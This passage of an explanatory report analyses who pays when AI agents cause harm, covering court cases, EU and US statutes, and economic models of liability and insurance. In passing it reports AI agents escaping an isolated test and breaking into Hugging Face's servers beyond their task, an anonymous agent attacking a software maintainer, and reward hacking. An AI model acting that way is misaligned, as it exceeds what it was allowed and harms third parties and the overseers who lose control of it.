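Under the bill, the owner of the fish farm would get the same $1,000 as everyone else. On job losses, Fortune (2026) similarly argues that public ownership of shares wouldn't necessarily make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. The bill could, however, help prevent harm to potential victims. The fund's seven-member board, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could oppose a dangerous release. None of the other plans gives outsiders a vote.

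A government that owns half of every large AI company also gains from the companies' output. Each dollar a court awards against one of them costs the public fund about 50 cents, and strict regulation would shrink everyone's annual cheque.

A better model for compensating people who have been harmed is the American scheme for vaccine injuries. Vaccine makers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The money compensates people injured by vaccines, who do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The tax spreads the cost of injuries across those who benefit from vaccines. A similar levy on AI agents would need a unit to tax in place of doses and a list of qualifying injuries.

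## Who pays under the law as it stands?

No fund like the vaccine scheme covers harm done by planning software, so the fish farm has to sue somebody to get $60,000 for its trout, and it needs a legal ground to sue. The table outlines the five main grounds, mostly as American courts apply them.

| Route | Possible defendants | What the claimant must prove | Where an automated system makes proof hard |
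|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who should have taken care, such as the deployer, developer or overseer | The defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the damage | Showing what a careful company would have done, and whose carelessness led to the output |
| Product liability | The manufacturer and often the seller | A defect in the product caused the damage | Showing that software is a product, and that one bad output in thousands is a defect |
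| Vicarious liability | An employer or similar principal | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | Finding a human wrongdoer |
| Public nuisance | Whoever created or maintains the danger | An unreasonable interference with a right the public shares (a private claimant must also have suffered a special kind of damage) | Showing that scattered incidents amount to one danger |
| Consumer law | A business that trades with the public | An unfair or deceptive practice | Tying what the software told one customer to a practice of the company |

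The fish farm has an easy case by these standards, because the packaging company broke its discharge permit. In many American states, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence, or as evidence of it, if the rule exists to prevent the type of harm that occurred. The farm wouldn't need to explain the planning model to a jury. The pharmacy wholesaler that couldn't buy boxes has almost no case. It lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and courts seldom allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

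If the overflow had been legal, the farm would have to show that a careful company would have tracked the level of the tank, and the companies it was suing would hold the records it needed to show this. American courts let claimants demand such records before trial, but the experts needed to interpret them could easily cost more than $60,000. Courts also sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, if such accidents rarely happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever went wrong. This works well for a barrel that falls out of a warehouse window but less well for an AI agent, because the developer, deployer and host each control part of the agent and can blame the others.

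### Blaming the chatbot

Jake Moffatt won a negligence claim against Air Canada over an answer from its website's chatbot. In November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada didn't accept claims after travel, as another page of the site explained, and it refused to pay.

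In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay the passenger, Jake Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The tribunal put the whole loss on Air Canada. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another, and the chatbot's supplier wasn't a party to the case.

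The tribunal in the Air Canada chatbot case summarized the airline's argument as amounting to a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. News reports often attribute that wording to the airline itself. The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. It also depended on the airline's duty to a customer who had asked it for information, so it wouldn't help someone who had never dealt with the company.

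California has since banned defendants from arguing that an AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The ban was a precaution, since California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had won with this argument.

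The law leaves all other defences in place. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had complained that the bill might keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three. If the packaging plant were in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the software had decided to run the presses all night. It could still argue that:

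- a heatwave killed the trout, not the ink
- no reasonable company would have foreseen the overflow
- the software firm deserves most of the blame, because its engineers left out the tank.

The fish farm would still have to prove every element of its claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee points out.

The foreseeability defence will probably cause the most trouble. A company that says "we couldn't have known the agent would do that" is making nearly the same argument that AB 316 forbids. Courts could separate the two by asking whether the type of harm was foreseeable, as the House of Lords did in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. The company could then argue that nobody would have expected pollution of any kind, but not that the software caused it in an unexpected way.

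### Suing the software supplier as an agent

Vicarious liability helps claimants who can't show that the employer itself was careless. If the night supervisor ignored an alarm, the company pays for her negligence. But if everybody on the shift took reasonable care and the software chose the runs, the company isn't vicariously liable, because no employee was negligent and courts don't treat software as capable of negligence.

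In *Mobley v. Workday*, pending in a federal court in California, the plaintiff uses the law of agency differently, to try to hold a software supplier liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that nobody read his application.

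American laws against job discrimination mainly bind employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that they delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. The alleged agent is Workday itself, a company with assets, so the objection that software can't hold legal duties doesn't apply.

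In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its tools were used in rejecting 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Mobley will have to compare the results for older and younger applicants across many employers with different jobs and settings. Workday maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions.

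A Colorado law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination, the court must divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was at fault.

Suppose a landlord's screening software costs a tenant $50,000 by discriminating against her, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the developer. The developer owes $30,000 and the landlord owes $20,000. The developer owes its share only if the landlord used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If the landlord had screened tenants with a tool sold for scheduling repairs, the developer would owe nothing under this rule.

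The law doesn't create joint and several liability, which would let the tenant collect the full $50,000 from either company. If the developer had gone bankrupt, she might get only $20,000. But the law voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's part in the discrimination. The developer couldn't use its licence to pass its $30,000 on to the landlord, although it could insure against the cost. For discrimination claims, this removes the kind of indemnity that OpenAI's terms of use require from businesses. Developers can still keep such clauses for uses they never intended, if they gave deployers the documentation the law requires.

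Colorado's law on automated decision-making gives individuals no new right to sue, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Tenants have to rely on existing discrimination law, and only the attorney general can enforce the new duties to notify people and offer them human review. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law would not help the fish farm, because nobody was making a decision about the farm's owner.

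### Sharing the loss with a careless driver

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide a loss between a driver and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

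The plaintiffs argued that Tesla shouldn't have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that the company hadn't warned them adequately. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the automatic speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, the jury found that the car had a defective design and inadequate warnings. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

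| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| McGee's 67% of the compensation | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | $242.6 million |

Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share of the compensation. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so the 67% of the fault that the jury assigned to him reduced what they could collect from Tesla without adding to what he paid. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, made up more than four-fifths of Tesla's bill. In February 2026, trial judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, and a higher court could reduce or cancel the punitive damages even if it kept the jury's division of fault.

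Neither Benavides nor Angulo had bought a Tesla or agreed to its terms, so the verdict supports claims by third parties. Such claims can depend heavily on technical evidence. Tesla said it couldn't find the car's detailed record of the crash, but a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. When an AI agent runs on its developer's servers, plaintiffs have no wrecked machine from which a specialist could recover such a record.

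### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, should make such evidence easier to get. It replaces a 1985 directive, explicitly treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after its sale.

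The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive eases this in several steps:

1. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form people can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
2. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
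3. If a proven defect typically causes that kind of damage, the court presumes that it did so here.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. The presumption about safety rules will also be less useful at first because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

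Manufacturers can ordinarily escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They can't use that defence for defects in software they still control, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. A contract can't limit the victim's claim either, so a $100 cap in the terms of use would have no effect.

The directive also differs from Florida's rule on sharing losses in that it doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when somebody else's act contributed to the damage. If a European court had found the same facts as the Miami jury, Tesla would have owed all of the compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But a European court would probably have awarded much less than $129 million, and most don't award punitive damages.

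A more serious limit is that only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The table shows how these rules apply to harm from a defective AI agent.

| What happens | Covered? |
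|---|---|
| It steers a warehouse robot into a visitor | Yes |
| It deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| It deletes a company's customer database | No |
| It spends $5,000 of its user's money on the wrong goods | No |
| It poisons a fish farm's trout | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction between injuries and lost money. It notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive doesn't change that. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is also exempt.

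The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. Governments have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so courts may have to decide when an update turns an old AI agent into a new product.

Many governments are late in putting the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*,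 expects the new rules to apply there from 9 December. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Other countries may have finished since the summer.

These delays matter to victims because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until it is written into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant can ask the court to interpret the old law in line with the directive, as far as the old law's wording allows, or can seek compensation from the government for the delay.

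Claimants in different countries will still have different rights after every country has implemented the rules. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. Developers of AI agents may rely on it often, since they can point out that nobody fully understands how their models choose actions. They would have difficulty using it for reward hacking, because researchers have documented that problem in detail.

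### The law that Europe dropped

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped some of the businesses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It covered negligence claims, including those brought by companies. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to the system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the defendant was at fault.

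The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation. *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) allows that American pressure may have played a part, but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. *AI liability directive* (European Parliament) reports that the Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. That objection suggests the proposal might well have failed without Vance's criticism. The same source dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025.

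The incidents with AI agents in 2026 reopened the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps that the withdrawal had left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 22 October Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, which the centre-right opposed. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

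The AI Act lets authorities inspect and fine companies, but it gives victims no right to compensation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. The Product Liability Directive generally doesn't cover a model that its developer never put on the market or into service, such as the research model that ran most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

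### Juries and social media

American juries considered the design of social-media products in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. sued over YouTube, which she had used since she was six, and Instagram, which she had used since she was nine. She argued that features such as endless scrolling had addicted her and worsened her depression. US law protects platforms from most claims over what other people post, so her lawyers focused on how the companies had designed their products.

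Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, argued that her problems had other causes. The jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and it did. It set compensation at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way, for a total of $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

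A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a consumer-law case brought by New Mexico. The state had accused Meta of misleading people about how safe children were on its platforms. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations. New Mexico could win these penalties without proving how much harm any particular child had suffered, so it avoided the hardest part of K.G.M.'s case. But civil penalties go to the state, so a child who had been hurt would still need to bring a claim for compensation.

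Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. The Los Angeles trial was a test case for thousands of similar claims, so its effect on settlements could matter far more to the companies than the $6 million.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Florida is trying nearly all of these routes at once. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing and of misleading the public about its dangers. It alleges that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped people plan mass shootings. The suit has ten counts:

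| Counts | Legal ground | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Florida's consumer-protection law | OpenAI's practices were unfair, unconscionable or deceptive, and it collected children's data without their parents' consent |
| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT properly and ignored warnings from its own scientists |
| 7 and 8 | Strict product liability | ChatGPT had a defective design and inadequate warnings |
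| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers public health and safety |

The strict-liability counts depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Courts have often declined to treat information and ideas as products, partly to protect free speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company, to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed. Florida's objections to ChatGPT's design, such as its memory feature and lack of age checks, fit that distinction better than the state's allegation that ChatGPT gives false information.

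The nuisance count may be harder to win. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it refused to extend nuisance law to making and selling lawful products. Florida's courts don't have to follow that decision, but OpenAI can make the same argument. The argument would be weaker against California's nuisance claim, which concerns how OpenAI tested its agents.

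All ten counts except fraudulent misrepresentation also name Altman personally. American executives can be liable for a company's wrongs if they personally took part in them, but not merely because of their job title. The complaint therefore alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out the GPT-4o model without sufficient safety review. If Florida can prove this, the court could order Altman to pay damages, as well as penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer law. Proving the allegations would require records of who decided what before the release.

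### Third parties harmed by AI agents

Someone harmed by another person's AI agent can take some encouragement from these cases. A company is unlikely to succeed in blaming its software, and California does not allow that defense. Benavides's family and Angulo recovered damages from a manufacturer they had no contract with, although the user was mostly at fault. If the Los Angeles verdict survives appeal, it would support claims that a company designed its software negligently, even where users' own choices contributed to the harm.

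But none of the decided cases involved an AI agent using tools to harm a stranger. Hugging Face, for example, could sue OpenAI for negligence over the break-in, and OpenAI's records of earlier escapes would help prove that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI might reply that Hugging Face's clean-up costs are purely financial losses. Courts haven't settled whether copying a company's data or running commands on its servers counts as damage to property.

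Hugging Face could also try the federal anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, which lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool of the person using it. If a court applied that reasoning to OpenAI's agents, it might find that OpenAI itself had accessed Hugging Face's servers. But the law requires intentional access, so the court would also have to decide whether the agents' apparent knowledge that they were exceeding their task could count as OpenAI's intention, which the Perplexity ruling doesn't settle.

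The law also does not settle how to divide a loss among several parties. The juries in Miami and Los Angeles each split responsibility between two parties. After an accident with an AI agent, a jury might have to assign percentages to the model's developer, the company that built the application, the deployer, the user and the owner of another agent that gave bad instructions. Where each party pays only its own share, each additional party makes it more likely that one of them is bankrupt or abroad, in which case the victim does not receive that share.

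Sometimes victims can't identify anyone to sue, like the software maintainer whom an anonymous AI agent attacked. The Product Liability Directive partly solves this for defective products by making a distributor liable if it can't name the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month. It also lets governments set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims who can't recover from anyone. But it doesn't cover damage to a person's reputation, and nobody can demand a name from a distributor if the operator downloaded free software and ran it at home.

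## Which liability rule makes the right party take care?

A damages award compensates a victim, but the prospect of having to pay one can also prevent the accident. Economists usually analyse this second effect with a model whose main results J. P. Brown published in 1973 and which Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School later extended. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, starts with a party that can reduce a risk by spending x on care. An accident does harm h and happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The best level of care, x*, minimises

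x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm.

Under strict liability, the party pays h whenever it causes an accident. Its own expected cost is x + p(x)h, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. If that standard is x*, the party again chooses x*, because more care would cost money for no benefit and less care would make it liable.

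Suppose a chemical works runs planning software like the packaging plant's, with a 10% chance each year of an overflow that would do $10 million of damage downstream. Engineers could cut the chance to 5% by checking each night's plan, for $300,000 a year. Under strict liability, the works expects to pay $800,000 a year with the engineers ($300,000 plus 5% of $10 million) and $1,000,000 without them, so it hires them. Under negligence, it pays $300,000 if it hires them and expects to pay $1,000,000 if it doesn't, so it hires them too.

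### What the court has to know

Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the damage. Under negligence, it also has to work out how much care was worth taking and how much the company took. A negligence standard can't include precautions the court can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example, or how closely an engineer at the works reads the plan at three in the morning. A strictly liable company has a reason to take those precautions too. Negligence can also produce too much care, since a company that can't predict the standard may overspend to be safe.

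The standard of care for AI agents is still unsettled, but a court doesn't have to wait for the industry to agree on one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI developer who ignores warning signs is in a weaker position than the tug owners, who had only failed to get the equipment that would have warned them.

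### How much of the activity

The two rules differ more in how much of a risky activity they allow. Suppose a company can open z such works, which together earn it b(z) before the costs of care and accidents. Everyone's interests taken together, it should choose z to maximise

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

A strictly liable company pays for both the engineers and the accidents that still happen, so it opens another works only if that works will earn more than $800,000 a year. Under the negligence rule, a company hires the engineers and owes nothing for those accidents, so it opens any works that will earn more than $300,000 a year. A works that earns $600,000 is then profitable for the company but leaves society as a whole $200,000 a year worse off. Shavell (1980) first developed this distinction between care and activity in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*.

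Strict liability has a corresponding weakness. Victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves or avoid the risk. A court can refuse damages to careless victims, but rarely asks whether they should have exposed themselves to the risk at all. This weakness matters little for people downstream, who can't do much about an overflow, but more for a business that gives an AI agent access to all its files.

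American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) criticises the requirement that an activity be uncommon. As more companies use AI agents, that requirement would become harder to meet, even if the total harm grew. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, writing in Noema, wants the law to treat the development of the most advanced AI systems like blasting or keeping wild animals, which are standard cases of strict liability.

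### A company with too little to lose

Now suppose the works owns only $4 million, so it can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $500,000 with the engineers ($300,000 plus 5% of $4 million) and $400,000 without them, so it doesn't hire them. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause.

| Rule and assets | Hires the engineers? | Company's expected cost | Everyone's expected cost |
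|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $10 million | Yes | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Strict liability, $4 million | No | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Negligence, $10 million | Yes | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Negligence, $4 million | Yes | $300,000 | $800,000 |

Negligence does better here because care removes the company's liability altogether, while under strict liability it only halves the chance of paying. The works therefore needs more than $6 million in assets to gain from hiring the engineers under strict liability, but only $3 million under negligence. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved the general result. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that the result can reverse when care costs money, because money spent on care is no longer available to victims, though it doesn't reverse with the figures above. Negligence loses its advantage if the court doesn't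 realise that the works should have hired engineers.

Large AI developers can pay for most accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Trout was less sure about start-ups, whose main assets are algorithms that may sell for little in bankruptcy and staff who can leave. These included Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion and now many times that. The problem is therefore likely to be worst among small companies that deploy AI agents, and for harms too large for any company to pay.

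### Assets, insurance and parent companies

A legislature could forbid anyone to run such a works without $10 million in assets. Shavell objects that this would also shut out companies whose activity is worth its risks. For example, the rule would close a works that has $4 million in assets and would earn $2 million a year. Society as a whole is better off with that works open, even if it takes no care, because the expected harm is $1 million.

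Compulsory insurance lets the works stay open. If the insurer can check whether the engineers are there, it can charge a premium of about $500,000 when they are and $1,000,000 when they aren't. The works then spends $300,000 on engineers to save $500,000 on its premium. Trout cites research by the economist Judson Boomhower on oil and gas drilling as evidence that an insurance requirement can improve safety where companies could otherwise escape liability through bankruptcy.

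Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that the requirement can make things worse if the insurer can't observe care. An uninsured works with $7 million would hire the engineers, since they would save it an expected $350,000. With full cover at a fixed premium, it would save nothing by hiring them. Insurers often respond with a deductible, a part of each loss that the customer pays. But the deductible would have to exceed $6 million to make hiring the engineers worthwhile, and the works with $4 million couldn't pay it. For small companies, then, the insurer has to inspect the precautions directly. With AI agents, that could mean reading their logs, as in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models how to insure them.

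Another remedy is to extend liability to a richer party. If the works belongs to a group with $100 million, a court could hold the parent company liable, and the parent would then insist on the engineers. Shavell finds that extending liability reduces risk to the extent that the additional party has assets at stake and can control the company that causes the harm. The same reasoning could apply to a lender or a cloud host that can refuse its services. But more defendants mean higher legal costs, and a lender that fears liability will charge more for its loans, which leaves the borrower with even less to lose. Parent companies may also sell their riskiest operations to owners with no money.

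Personal liability for directors, which Florida is seeking against Sam Altman, can make them too cautious. The company pays for precautions while the director's own savings are at risk, so a director may approve precautions that cost far more than they are worth, or decline to serve. Companies can buy insurance for their directors to prevent this, but it also weakens directors' incentive to take care. Shavell also mentions criminal penalties, since people with no money can still fear prison, though prison is expensive for society.

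### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harms would bankrupt any company, and Weil points out that once a possible disaster is that large, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets larger. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting for such disasters in advance, by adding punitive damages when a related but smaller accident happens.

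Suppose a weakness in a company's AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million a year, almost none of which the company would pay. The same weakness has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 million. If courts add $20 million in punitive damages to each smaller accident, the company expects to pay an extra $1 million a year, which matches the expected harm from the disaster.

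Economists already had a different use for punitive damages, which was to make wrongdoers pay for accidents that victims can't trace to them. If a wrongdoer pays for only one accident in five for this reason, Shavell would multiply the damages by five. Weil would instead use punitive damages to charge for an accident that hasn't happened.

Weil would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also make the disaster less likely. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify. OpenAI could have prevented it by isolating its test properly or stopping the run in June, and both precautions would probably also help against agents that escape and do much more damage.

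The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which Weil acknowledges:

- Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the right award is $200 million. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* asks researchers to do the groundwork for such estimates.
- A disaster may come without smaller accidents beforehand. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with such risks. It also can't charge a leading developer for the harm done when its rivals speed up to catch it.
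- Companies might learn to prevent the smaller accidents while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil accepts this risk and would base the award heavily on how closely the two are connected.
- American courts normally require seriously bad conduct before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $200 million for a $10 million accident would be twenty times.

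A company with $4 million can't pay $20 million in punitive damages either. By February 2026, Weil was combining the proposal with strict liability and a duty to carry more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

### When two companies can both reduce the risk

The software firm could also make the works safer, for example by adding the tank to its planning model. Suppose the chance of an overflow is 15% if neither company takes care, 10% if one does and 5% if both do, and care costs each company $300,000. Each company's care then prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so both should take it.

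| Rule | Who takes care | Chance of an overflow | Everyone's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the developer alone | Developer | 10% | $1.3 million |
| Strict liability for the deployer alone | Deployer | 10% | $1.3 million |
| Strict liability, split equally | Neither | 15% | $1.5 million |
| Negligence for both | Both | 5% | $1.1 million |

If either the developer or the deployer pays for all the harm, the other gains nothing from being careful. An equal split does worse, because each company's care would save it only half of the $500,000, which is less than the care costs. Care is worthwhile for a company only if it bears more than 60% of the harm, and two companies can't both do that.

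A negligence rule avoids the problem because a company pays for the whole loss if it alone was careless. If the developer takes care, the deployer can either spend $300,000 on precautions and owe nothing, or save the money and expect to pay $1,000,000. However, the court has to judge both companies' care correctly, and when both are careful, the people downstream bear the remaining damage. Statutes that divide liability by fault, such as Colorado's, are closer to this rule than to a fixed split, because a company can reduce its share by being careful.

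### What a contract between them can fix

The two companies could also solve the problem themselves. If the developer is strictly liable, it can take $400,000 off the licence fee on condition that the works hires the engineers. The works gains $100,000 after paying them, and the developer gains $100,000 from the lower risk. Under the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain without obstacles will reach an efficient arrangement whoever the law makes liable. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the theorem to AI agents and stress that courts and legislators must first settle who has which rights.

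The bargain works only if the two companies can negotiate and check on each other. A developer with a hundred thousand customers offers standard terms and can't see whether each one has engineers on duty. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add that such a contract doesn't help the victim. If the law makes only the deployer liable and the deployer can't be made to pay damages, both companies can profit from taking no precautions.

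Similar problems arise when AI agents direct other AI agents. Gabison and Xian observe that if liability covers only the coordinating agent, nobody has a reason to improve the agents below it. The company behind the coordinating agent could demand better agents from its suppliers, but only if it can tell which agent caused the failure.

Kolt suggests placing liability on those who can prevent the harm and have the resources to repair it. This test is sensible when one company meets both conditions, but at the works, the developer might have the money while only the deployer knows how full the tank is.

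In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors shifted some of the blame from a generative AI system's deployer to its user. If each defendant pays only its own share, this shift gives the deployer less reason to be careful, and the victim may recover less because users usually have less money. The paper recommends joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users, which Nevada and Oregon already apply to certain environmental harms. Under this rule, a deployer with a small share of the fault may have to pay for a bankrupt user, although it could protect itself by requiring users to carry insurance.

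### What recent models add

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, which helps all the companies. It then negotiates fees with each company, and each company decides whether to do further safety training. Finally, the companies compete for business, and unsafe AI behaviour raises their costs.

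Competition generally leads the companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, since the fees don't repay it for all the benefit its safety work creates. Tsoy finds a similar result when the provider is liable for accidents. In the table above, liability gives the developer a reason to take care. Tsoy's result differs because the fees in that market can adjust to pass costs between the companies.

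Legal minimum standards raise safety in the model, although strict ones lower profits and might drive the provider out of the market. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one company, found that weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy doesn't find this after adding competition and bargaining, so the effect may depend on the details of a market. Both results concern ordinary errors, because Tsoy excludes catastrophes. Harm to strangers counts only if it costs the companies money through fines or lost reputation.

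*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* also finds that the provider needs to bear some of the loss. If insurance covers everything and the provider owes nothing, the provider spends too little on safety. It might still promise to cover customers' losses to attract them, but only if the promise persuades enough of them to sign. If a contract is worth $40,000 and the promise has an expected cost of $2,000 per customer, it has to raise the chance that a customer signs by more than five percentage points.

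### What insurers will cover

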